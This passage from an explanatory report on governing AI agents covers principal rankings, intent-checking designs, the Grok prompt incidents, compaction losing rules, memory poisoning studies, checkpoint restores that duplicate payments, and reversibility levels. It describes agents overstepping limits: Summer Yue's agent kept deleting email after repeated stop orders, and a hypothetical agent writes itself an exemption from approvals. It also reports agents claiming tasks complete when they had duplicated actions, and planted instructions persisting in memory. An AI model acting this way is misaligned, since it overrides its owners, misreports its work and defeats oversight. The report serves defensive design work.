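There is a good case for letting two people share ownership of an objective. A finance director and a department head may both have to agree on what a purchasing agent is for, and companies routinely share decisions like this. Requiring both to approve a change also protects against one of them being careless or dishonest.

The case against having two owners is that they may disagree. If either can change the objective alone, neither passes the exclusive-control test. For example, one may write "cut travel costs" and the other "get staff to clients quickly". The agent receives both instructions and has to decide how to balance them for each flight, so in practice the agent sets the objective.

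Two people can own an objective jointly, but not separately. Joint ownership means any change needs both of them, so there is still only one way to change the objective. It makes sense to let either owner withdraw the objective and stop the agent alone, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than an unwanted action. But under joint ownership, an outdated objective stays in force for as long as the owners can't agree on a new one, which is another reason to give objectives an expiry date.

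Many objectives that appear to be jointly owned are really two objectives with one owner each, and nobody owns the rule for choosing between them.

### How developers rank principals

Model developers supply such a rule by training their models to rank instructions. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. UCSF's reference page *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to a version dated 18 December 2025, which still has the first four. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the difference between hard rules and defaults with two requests. A user who asks for help making a bomb runs into a rule that neither users nor developers can override. A user who asks the model to roast them should generally get the roast, because the policy against abuse is a default with less authority than the user. OpenAI wrote both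 policies, so its instructions appear at both the top and the bottom of a ranking that applies to instructions rather than people.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the companies and individuals who build products on the model), then to users. The order isn't strict. An operator may narrow what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them, and Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why. A few prohibitions apply no matter who is asking, including Anthropic.

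Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026, which Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports is 37 pages long. The code ranks first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft was not yet training models on the code and planned to revise it towards the end of 2026 to guide models from 2027. The draft covers only Microsoft's own family of models, not others that Microsoft uses or hosts. A customer using a Microsoft product therefore has to find out which model is answering to know which ranking applies.

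All three agree that text the agent retrieves, whether from a file, a web page or a tool, has no authority of its own.

### What a ranking cannot enforce

A ranking determines which text the model should follow when instructions conflict, but not who can write that text. The model cannot independently check who put a passage in a system or developer message, so anyone who can edit the passage has the authority of its label. The "operator" may also be a company of several thousand people. That company has a single place in the rankings and decides for itself which employee may speak for it.

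A ranking doesn't bind whoever is at the top either. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025), noticed this in an earlier version of the Model Spec, which moved all the other rules inside the chain of command. Whoever held the highest level, then called the platform level, could change those rules. This is reasonable if the developer deserves the trust, but the people who depend on the model have to judge that for themselves.

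Training makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. Microsoft acknowledges this by describing its code as a north star and not a guarantee of present performance. Hennis advises companies to treat the code "as evidence, not as a control". It has some value as evidence because a clause about stopping conditions is specific enough for a buyer to test.

Rankings are still useful. Unlike ordinary software, a model that has learned one can handle a conflict nobody foresaw and try to infer what a company wanted from a badly worded instruction.

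### Statements of intent that software checks

The main alternative is to keep the objective outside the model and compare each action with it. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* describes such a design. A responsible person, such as a chief financial officer, writes an Intent, which the agent can't create, change or revoke. The Intent contains a goal in plain language, conditions that a program can check, guidance for borderline cases, an expiry date, and the name of the person who decides anything outside its scope.

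In Haryanto's running example, the officer allows an agent to recommend spending as long as the company keeps at least six months of runway, the time until its cash runs out. Suppose the company has $1 million and spends $80,000 a month. The agent proposes a $500,000 purchase, names the Intent it is acting under and cites the accounts as evidence. A separate program, the Enforcer, calculates that the remaining $500,000 would last 6.25 months, so the proposal passes.

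A second model then checks the proposal against the plain-language goal and the guidance. It can refuse a proposal the program approved, or refer it to the named person, but it can't overrule the program's refusal. If both approve, the Enforcer carries out the action, because the agent can only make requests from a fixed vocabulary. The system logs every decision and links it to the evidence. If an unexpected bill cuts the cash to $200,000, enough for two and a half months, the system marks the earlier approval as stale and the agent has to propose the purchase again.

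Such an Intent would pass all four ownership tests. Whether the design would work is another question, since nobody has built or tested it. Haryanto lists seven ways it could fail even with every component in place:

- An attacker compromises the Enforcer.
- Someone corrupts the accounts, and the Enforcer reasons correctly from false figures.
- The agent repeats an approved proposal in the moment before the system marks it as stale.
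- So many borderline cases reach the named person that they approve everything.
- The agent satisfies the wording of a vague condition and defeats its purpose.
- The log grows until checks are too slow for people to wait for.
- Two Intents contradict each other, and no rule decides between them.

A dishonest or lazy author can also write a useless condition. Haryanto's example requires 45 minutes of runway, which would let a company with $10,000 in the bank hire fifty engineers. The program would enforce that condition as written. The second model might flag it, but Haryanto considers this only a partial defence and wants people outside the loop to review Intents and more than one of them to sign.

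Another weak point in the design is that the agent chooses which active Intent to act under at each step, and the Enforcer checks the proposal against that one. An agent with a strict Intent and a loose one could pick the loose one every time. Haryanto requires precedence rules for overlapping mandates but leaves open how they should work. He doubts that simple rules would hold up, because the technically correct order may not match who has power in the institution, such as when a mandate to protect lives conflicts with one to save money. If the rules can't settle a conflict, Haryanto proposes sending both Intents to a person.

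Haryanto's log makes tampering visible by identifying each entry with a hash, a short code computed from its content. A hash can show that a text has changed, but to show who wrote it, the author would have to add a digital signature, which software can check against the author's known key. The paper doesn't require signatures for ordinary Intents, but they would be a natural addition, and two incidents at xAI show what they could and couldn't do.

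### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and its model Grok has an account on the social network X that replies publicly when users tag it. On 14 May 2025 the account began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about entirely different subjects. Users noticed within hours, because the replies were public and bizarre.

The next day, xAI said that someone had changed the account's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The person had instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI did not name the person or say how long the change was live. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

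Less than two months later the account was posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI's statement of 12 July traced the behaviour to a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and this time blamed nobody in particular. The update affected code that ran before the model received its input, and caused the system to append instructions that xAI had retired. Among other things, they told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to give extremist replies to extremist posts.

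The old instructions were live for 16 hours. xAI said its staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and it switched off the account's replies that afternoon. Its engineers then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. Afterwards the company removed the retired code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

In both cases the model seems to have done roughly what a ranking would require. The text arrived with the company's authority, and Grok followed it. (One can argue that a better-trained model would have refused to praise Hitler whatever its prompt contained, and hard rules exist for such cases. It is less clear that a model should refuse to mention a political topic when the company tells it to.)

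The May change failed the test of exclusive control because one person could bypass the review. If the harness had loaded only prompts signed by two reviewers, that person would have had to change the harness too. The July incident involved no rogue author, and signing the prompt file would not have prevented it because the extra lines came from code elsewhere. To catch them, the harness would have had to check the complete instructions just before sending them to the model. Even that check might have missed the old lines if xAI had signed them while they were in use, because a signature stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it. Retiring an instruction therefore has to include making it impossible to load.

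These are xAI's accounts of its own failures. The July explanation at least gives times and quoted lines, which make it specific enough that an insider could contradict it.

### When the user and the company disagree

In the earlier example, an employer wants mailboxes kept under quota. Suppose a user whose mailbox is full asks the agent to keep every message from a long project. All three rankings generally favour the company, so the agent should not quietly exceed the quota, but it should not quietly archive the project either. The user owns one objective and the company owns the other, and neither has told the agent how to trade them off, so the useful thing to do is stop and explain the conflict. If the company intends the quota as a constraint, the mail server can enforce it without the agent's help.

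Suppose the company instructs the agent, in its prompt, to report newsletters as unsubscribed while leaving the subscriptions running, because the company earns money from the senders. Claude should refuse under Anthropic's constitution, since the instruction turns it against the user. But no structural control protects this user, because the company runs the harness, writes the prompt and holds the credentials, and any limits it builds will serve its own purposes. The user has to rely on the model's training, the law, and whatever they can check independently, such as whether the newsletters keep coming.

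### When a retrieved document contains an instruction

An instruction in a stranger's email has no authority over an agent, because the sender is not a principal. But an agent that files expense claims has to follow instructions in the company's expense policy, such as attaching a receipt for anything over $50. If it ignored every instruction in retrieved text, its claims would be rejected. The policy has authority because the company told the agent to follow it, and OpenAI's Model Spec lets a principal explicitly delegate authority to a document in this way. That delegation covers how to file a claim. An instruction on the same page to email the claimant's bank details to a new supplier would fall outside it, because it would add a new objective.

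Who can edit the policy page matters as much as what it contains. If only the finance department can change the policy, the department owns those instructions. If the policy is on a wiki that every contractor can edit, the company has unintentionally let every contractor instruct the agent.

Software that checks Intents would stop the transfer of bank details, because no Intent covers it. It would be less effective against an instruction that stays within the task. For example, an email might claim that the bank's statements are now newsletters. The agent has permission to archive newsletters, so archiving the statements would look authorized. A list of approved senders that the agent can't edit would catch this. A check against the plain-language goal probably wouldn't, unless the second model happened to flag the email's claim as suspect.

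### When an agent edits its own instructions

Coding agents commonly load a file of standing instructions from the project folder at the start of each session. They also work in that folder, so by default they may be able to edit the file. Users often want this. For example, a user tired of repeating "run the tests before you finish" can ask the agent to add it to the file.

Suppose that the agent, after waiting a long time for an approval, adds a line to the file saying that small releases don't need one. In the current session the line has no authority, because the Model Spec gives none to the model's own messages. In the next session the harness loads the file, and in Codex the text of such a file enters the input under the user's role. The model's own line now ranks as a user's instruction, so a model that follows the ranking perfectly will obey it.

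A rule against editing the file has the same weakness as any other rule in a prompt. Making the file read-only for the agent's account works better, as long as the restriction also covers the command line. The agent can then propose a change and the owner can apply it, which leaves a record of who decided. Version control, which keeps every past state of a file, would show what had changed but would not by itself keep the new line out of the next session.

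Haryanto's design is stricter. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it can't carry an undeclared goal forward, but it also can't keep a useful habit until a person writes it into an Intent. A company that doesn't want this limitation can split the file, with the owner's instructions in a part the agent can only read and the agent's own notes in a part it can write. The harness can label the notes as the agent's, but only training makes the model give them less weight.

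## Persistent state: what an agent carries from one step or session to the next

A coding agent that adds a line to its own instruction file changes nothing until a later session loads that file. Persistent state is anything that, like the file, outlasts a step or a session and can affect what the agent does later. The model retains nothing between queries, so this state sits with the harness, on the agent's machine or at an outside service, where a reviewer can look for it. For the newsletter agent, the list might run as follows:

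| State | Who can write it | Who can read it | How long it lasts | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | The harness, from messages, tool results and the model's output | The model; anyone with the session log | Until compaction or the end of the session | Start a new session |
| Compaction summary | A model, usually the agent's own | The model; operators, if the harness saves it | Until the next compaction or the end of the session | Start a new session |
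| Memory files and databases | The user, the memory software and often the agent | Every later session that loads them | Indefinitely | Delete the entries and all copies |
| Workspace | The agent and anyone who shares the folder | The same | Until someone deletes it | Replace it with a clean copy |
| Scheduled jobs | Any account that may create them | The scheduler | Until someone cancels them | Cancel them at the scheduler |
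| Cached credentials | Login programs and the harness | Any program under the same account | Until they expire | Revoke them at the service that issued them |
| Standing approvals ("always allow") | The user | The harness | One session, or until the user withdraws them | Remove them from the harness's settings |
| Messages for other agents | Any agent that can reach the shared queue or file | The receiving agent | Until the receiver deletes them | Empty the queue and check what the receiver saved |

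(The section on approval gates covers how often users grant standing approvals.)

An operator who switches on a memory feature knows it exists and can usually inspect what it stores. Other state persists without anyone deciding to keep it, such as a browser that is still logged in or a nightly job from an abandoned experiment. Examples include PocketOS's stray token and the retired lines that returned to Grok's instructions. This state can survive a wipe because operators clear only what is on their list. A reviewer can find much of it by comparing the agent's account before and after a session, looking for new files, processes, scheduled jobs and logins.

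### How a summary loses a rule

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies compaction in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens (word fragments) in use with a threshold, which harnesses usually set at 90–95% of what the model can take in. When the history reaches the threshold, the harness has a model summarise the work so far. It then discards the history and starts a new input with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

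Suppose the newsletter agent has been told to suggest deletions but not delete anything, and it has read 400 emails. A summary might record that the user wants the inbox cleaned up, that 212 of the emails are promotions, and that the rest of the inbox comes next. All of this is true, and the agent can continue from it, but the summary leaves out the instruction not to delete anything.

Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task and may omit prohibitions, which it needs only to continue correctly. The agent can also recover its objective from traces such as half-finished files, but a prohibition it has obeyed usually leaves no trace. Each later summary condenses the one before, so a lost prohibition stays lost unless somebody repeats it.

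### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue blamed compaction for her agent's failure to wait as instructed. In posts of 23 February 2026, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, she wrote, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Tom's Hardware reports that readers later told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they were right, a control outside the model was available, but her messages didn't trigger it because they contained other words, so an emergency stop has to accept any wording a frightened person might use.

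Yue herself concluded that the agent had lost the rule. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This answer doesn't disprove her diagnosis, because her question contained the rule and the model could have agreed without having had the rule in its input an hour earlier. Only the summary or a log of the model's inputs could show whether the rule was there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the account to Yue and lists a single news report.

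### How often rules survive

Yue's explanation is at least plausible, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, tools to list, read and delete email, and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted email after compaction and a neutral message such as "continue".

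The rule survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. Deletions followed in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75, so losing the rule made a deletion much more likely but not certain. In one session, the summary also changed the task to deleting promotional mail and spam. Such changes may explain why deletions still occurred in 13 sessions when the rule was repeated right after compaction.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether the summary itself causes models to break rules. Seven models received requests that broke a rule stated earlier, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. GLM did well because of its summaries; when it worked from a summary that DeepSeek had written, it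 broke the rule in 53% of runs. A company that uses a cheaper model to write summaries therefore has to test that model together with the one that works from them.

Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, so the 30% is a stress-test figure and is less useful than the comparison between channels. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. It raised them by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was a memory entry. Compaction also increased violations far more for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, than for norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

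Salle and colleagues worked with stronger models on longer, more realistic jobs. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. The first summary lost about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth lacked about two, although the harness had asked for constraints to be kept. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. Forcing more frequent compaction hardly changed the task scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, so a company that watches only task scores would not notice the loss. (The lost rules did not start the cheating in these runs, which began before the first compaction.)

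The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of these constraints. It dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

That 81% is far above the 17% average that Wang and colleagues report for the summarising methods they tested. In their tests, most rules appeared once, at the start of a long conversation, and most of the models were small. The real sessions are probably the better guide to coding agents in ordinary use, but their results for prohibitions are still discouraging. A prohibition with a 37% chance of being lost at each compaction would survive three compactions about a quarter of the time. The gap between Codex and Opus suggests that newer models may write better summaries.

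### Planted and mistaken memories

Memory carries the opposite risk, that text meant to disappear when a session ends persists into later ones. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked a single planted instruction through five memory systems. Before each session, the memory system retrieved entries related to the user's request, and the harness inserted them ahead of the request. After the session, the system turned a record of it into new entries. The researchers added the instruction to one tool result in the first session, then gave the agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, a series of ordinary tasks.

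Four of the systems stored the instruction in some form in nearly every run. The fifth, Mem0, stored it in 61%, possibly because it extracts facts and discards the rest. The instruction then steered at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system. After another model refined the wording against each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

Monitoring only the session in which the agent reads the malicious text would miss many of these attacks. With the memory system A-MEM, the refined instruction took effect immediately in 19% of runs and in a later session in 71%. It also spread, because when an agent acts on a planted instruction, the memory system may record the action as a new entry that looks like established practice. Of the later sessions that retrieved the refined instruction, 37% to 63% retrieved at least one of these new entries, so deleting the original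 entry is not enough.

A full memory offers some protection, because planted text has to compete with everything else stored there. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary sessions, the planted instruction never influenced a later task in a system called Letta, but it still did in 45% of runs in another system, Memora. All these figures assume that the agent reads the attacker's text, which is a fair assumption for a mailbox.

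Consumer products have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could be made to store false memories about a user, and that defences written into the prompt worked inconsistently. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that filters that check each entry as the system writes it become much less effective against anything subtler than a directly false entry. The harm may come from a combination of entries, or appear only in a particular situation.

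A memory can also be wrong without an attacker. An agent might conclude from one hectic week that its user always wants invoices paid on the day they arrive, and every later session would start from that assumption. A correct memory can also be changed or lost. After Yue complained, her agent wrote her rule into a file called MEMORY.md, which survives compaction. But an agent that can add a rule can usually reword or remove it too. And if the harness loads the file only at the start of a session, compaction can drop the rule from the agent's input while the file stays intact.

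### Drift of the goal

Over a long run, an agent can also drift from the goal it was given. Arike and colleagues showed in 2025 that agents under adversarial pressure could depart from the goal in their system prompt as their history grew. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent models resisted this much better in a simulation where they had to maximise a hedge fund's profits. But when these models continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift. A company that starts a job on a cheap model and hands it to a better one may therefore pass on the cheap model's mistakes through the history.

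*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that drift covers at least two failures that need different repairs. In the first, the goal is missing from the later input, for example because a summary left out that only newsletters more than a year old should be removed. In the second, the goal is present but the model no longer connects it to the right object, and might apply the one-year limit to the wrong folder. Re-inserting the goal repairs only the first failure.

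Neither is easy to detect from outside, because a good agent revises its intermediate goals as it learns. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no standard criterion for telling drift from sensible adaptation. A reviewer can at least compare the agent's current plan with the objective its owner last approved, if someone keeps a copy of that objective outside the agent's history.

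### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

Many harnesses save copies of the agent's state, called checkpoints, so the agent can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint can recover the conversation and sometimes the files, but it can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that has to send Bob $500. The agent generates a reference number and makes the transfer. Bob's receipt service then returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the harness restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays again with a new reference number. Banks commonly ignore a second request with the same reference number, which prevents double payment when an ordinary program resends the same request. Here the numbers differ, so Bob receives $1,000.

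*Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a payment workflow in LangGraph, a widely used framework, that saves its state only after both the payment and the receipt check are complete. If the workflow crashes between the two, the agent resumes from a state that shows the payment as approved but not yet made, so it pays again on the same approval. In a simulation with the model Qwen3-32B, all ten restored runs paid twice, while none of ten runs without a restore did. Zheng and colleagues chose the worst moment for the checkpoint, so although the placement is realistic, the result demonstrates the mechanism and not how often it happens.

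A restore can also bring back old permissions. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data reappeared after a rewind, and the agent used it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but not when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

Inspecting a restored agent may not reveal that it has repeated completed work. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested a checkpoint feature in the CrewAI framework. The documentation said that resuming would not repeat completed work, but the framework repeated a completed step. Its internal counter still ended on the correct number because the framework had rebuilt its state from the initial values. Only a separate count of external effects showed that the step had run twice.

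### Unique keys and a record of effects

An agent can also duplicate an action without being restored, because a request can time out and leave the agent unsure whether it went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before retrying, though sensible, can't always work. Suppose a payment request times out and the account shows no payment. The request may be lost or still on its way, and the agent can't tell which. If it waits and then retries, the original request may still arrive, and the agent will have paid twice. Waiting solves the problem only if the delay has a known upper limit.

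The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. A service that supports keys carries out the first request with a given key and answers any repeat with the stored result. Li tested nine recent models in simulated services, across 25,930 episodes. When only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models duplicated an action in just 0.5% of episodes, but when the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56%. When every non-repeatable action could carry a key, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. With long, unpredictable delays, even waiting an hour before checking did worse than using keys, and it took about 50 simulated minutes per task, compared with less than one minute with keys. The agents' own reports were unreliable, since they described the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that contained a duplicate.

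Keys help only if a retry uses the same key as the original. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries did further harm, mostly in shopping tasks. In a pilot of 17 episodes, a small model that had to supply its own keys gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote the code, so the keys did not help. Li's stronger models usually reused their keys.

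Software could instead derive the key from the content of the request, but then it could not distinguish a mistaken repeat from a legitimate one. On Trofimov and Novikov's data, content-derived keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. They would also have matched actions the task required in 30 episodes, such as putting a product back in a cart that the agent had emptied. In a third of the harmful recoveries, the agent did something other than duplicate an effect, such as ordering the wrong product, which keys are not designed to prevent.

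The harness is therefore the better place to create the key. It can assign a key to each intended action and log the key and the request before sending anything. The log must be outside the checkpoint so that a restore does not rewind it. When the agent resumes, the harness looks for requests without a recorded result and resends them under their old keys. It is hard to recognise a newly worded request as the same action. Zheng and colleagues propose that a second model compare the new request with the log, return the recorded result if the intent is the same, and block the request if, say, the recipient has changed. They have not built this, and the second model could err.

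Using a new key for every attempt is a worse mistake than giving two different actions the same key. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that when two actions share a key, the second is visibly refused, whereas new keys allow silent duplicates again. If the service does not accept keys, the agent should ask a person before it retries.

### What the other remedies cost

The lowest-overhead way to avoid losing rules is to keep them outside the summarised history and have the harness insert them into every input. Chen re-inserted the rule after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero for all seven models. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions. The rules must first be identified, and Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads only the user's messages to do this. It retained more than 90% of the rules and took at most 13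 seconds per 100,000 tokens. A stored list of rules can also preserve one that the user has since withdrawn, so the list needs an owner and a way to remove entries.

A re-inserted rule is still only an instruction, so an agent can still break it. When Chen added a fake operator message claiming to replace the rules, violations rose to 17%. Labelling the real rules as impossible to override only reduced violations to 10%.

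Requiring separate permission to write to memory helps guard against planted entries. The agent can propose an entry, and the user or another program decides whether to store it. Reviewing every entry takes time, and people will start approving entries without reading them. A harness could instead forbid memory writes in any session that reads text from outsiders, but the newsletter agent reads such text in every session, so it could never store anything. A compromise is to let it store only values in fixed fields, such as a sender's address. An attacker could still get a wrong address stored, but not an instruction to forward invoices.

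Recording the provenance of each entry (which session and document it came from) mainly helps with cleanup. Once an operator finds a planted instruction, software can delete every entry from the sessions that retrieved it, though this also deletes some good memories.

Expiry dates limit how long an undiscovered mistake can do damage, but they require the agent to ask users again for preferences and approvals. Planted instructions don't reliably lose influence on their own. In Yang and colleagues' longer runs, their influence faded over time in four of the memory systems, but in Letta they still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. An entry that the agent derives from an older one should inherit the older entry's expiry date. Otherwise, the agent could keep renewing a planted instruction indefinitely.

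All of these can fail, so the operator also needs a tested reset. A tester can put a harmless marker in each kind of state, such as an invented phrase in memory, a scheduled job that writes one line to a log, and a dummy credential. They then run the reset, start a new session and search for the markers. The test should include restoring a backup, because backups can bring back what a reset removed. Zheng and colleagues cite a report of single-use tokens reappearing after a restore in Vault, a program for storing secrets. But the reset must not erase the log of completed payments, the keys or the list of used approvals, or the reset agent may pay Bob again.

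## Irreversibility: deciding whether an action can be undone

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with the records, authority and time available. This depends on what the action changed, whether a full copy of the earlier state exists, who has the authority to restore it, how long they have, and who has already seen or acted on the change. For example, an agent that has paid Bob $500 twice can ask him to return the second payment, but it can't take the money out of his account.

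The same operation can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. A mailbox owner can restore a message from Gmail's trash for 30 days, after which it is permanently deleted. Whether an action can be undone also depends on who is trying to undo it. Railway's staff could restore PocketOS's deleted volume, although PocketOS itself could not.

Whether an action can be undone is separate from how much harm it does. A typo in a public post is trivial even though it is irreversible, and taking a hospital's booking system offline for an hour is serious even though it can be reversed. Permission doesn't make an action reversible either, because an owner who allows an agent to send email still can't unsend a message. A model's confidence affects how often someone will need to undo its actions, but not whether they can.

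### Three requirements and five levels

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. A full record of that state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever has to undo the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

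A detailed log may satisfy the first requirement and neither of the others. The paper's scheme, Reversibility Classes, sorts tool calls into five levels by what recovery would take:

| Level | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example from the paper's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act | Show the changes selected for the next commit |
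| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Commit a change to a project's history |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost, with an acceptable result | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Clear the selection of changes for the next commit |
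| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Run any command that changes a database |

For the newsletter agent, searching the mailbox is R0 and archiving a message is R1. Cancelling a paid subscription that the owner can restart for a small fee is R2. Changing the mailbox password is R3, like all changes to credentials and access. Forwarding a private message to a stranger is R4.

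Each tool is rated by the worst thing it could do, so the database command in the table ranks high. Rules can lower the level for narrowly defined harmless uses, and an unlisted tool counts as R4. A company can also lower a level by first saving a copy of the earlier state, as long as the harness confirms the copy before the call runs. A copy doesn't lower the level of a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi's software checks only that someone has declared and confirmed the copy, so the company still has to make it and know how to restore it.

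### Where an undo command falls short

Waghmare and Sufi rate a public post R4 even if the platform has a delete button, because some people will have read the post before the company deletes it. Side effects are harder to classify. Moving a meeting may notify every guest, and the scheme would rate that change only by whether the meeting can be moved back, while a stricter reviewer would also count the notifications.

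Suppose an agent edits a shared file, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and the owner wants the agent's edit removed. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also removes the colleague's paragraph. In the paper's tests, a plain restore erased the later work in all eight cases where there was any. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four cases where the two had changed separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. The four cases in each group differed only in character set and line endings, so they show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

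Git has a command that undoes the latest commit and leaves the files alone. It worked for ordinary commits, but during a merge, when Git is combining two lines of work, it restored the files without the markers recording that a merge was in progress. Someone who then finished the merge would record it as an ordinary change, and the project's history would lose its link to the other line. Because the command undoes whichever commit is latest, it also removed a contributor's commit from the history and kept the agent's when the contributor had committed after the agent.

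An agent that creates a database table can undo this by deleting the table. If the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite, the database used in these tests, also creates an internal table to keep count, which remains, empty, after the deletion. Few people would mind, so R2 suits this case. Deleting the table does more harm if a colleague has added a row in the meantime, because that row is lost. The database then looks exactly as it did before the agent acted, so a test that compares the two states would report a perfect recovery. An undo has to remove the agent's effect and keep what other people did afterwards.

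Whether an action can be undone can depend on the program. In the researchers' tests, reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. They automated Safari differently, which may partly explain this. None of the three browsers recovered a draft from a rich-text editor.

### How good are the ratings?

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help rate 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, which are connectors like the one Railway offers to agents. They rated 333 tools R0 and 115 R4. These draft ratings cover the available tools, so they don't measure how often deployed agents do something irreversible, which the section on approval gates discusses.

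The Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard these servers follow, already lets a tool carry labels for whether it only reads, whether it destroys anything, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches the outside world. The tool's developer writes the labels, so the standard requires software to distrust them unless it trusts the server. Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into levels for the 481 tools whose labels they could verify, and 118 tools came out differently from their own ratings. For 61 of those, the difference would change whether the agent pauses for approval. Using the labels instead of the ratings would remove the pause for 20 tools and add one for 41. The comparison can't determine which source is right, because nobody has established the correct level for most of these tools. It does show that the labels have no way to mark an action as compensable.

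Sufi also reviewed 150 of the draft ratings and gave a level to 148 of the tools, matching the draft for only 75. Of the other 73, Sufi rated 67 higher. The draft had put 31 of the reviewed tools at R1, where an agent may act first and notify the owner afterwards, and Sufi kept only one at that level. Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, so the match rate doesn't measure accuracy or independent agreement. But a company that adopts these levels should expect its own staff to disagree about them, and should be especially wary of R1 ratings.

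To estimate how the levels would work in practice, the researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted how often different policies would have paused the agent. One policy, the write rule, requires approval for every call that writes something. Another, the session guard, uses the levels and also tracks whether the agent has read any data. Once it has, the guard treats any call that could carry data to an unapproved address as R4. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The guard would have paused that action in all 29 runs, and the write rule in 18. In 1,209 benign runs, the guard would have paused the agent 1,904 times and the write rule 1,895 times.

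The guard makes all 11 extra catches by treating a request for a web page as a possible leak, since the address can contain data. If it treated fetching a page as ordinary reading, it would also catch only 18. The count excludes another 18 successful attacks that the researchers could not trace to a single action. A replay can't show how a person would have answered at each pause or what the agent would have done next, so it doesn't measure prevented harm. The gap of nine approvals is small, and both policies interrupt often. Of the 770 benign runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the guard without a pause.

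### What a change of plan costs

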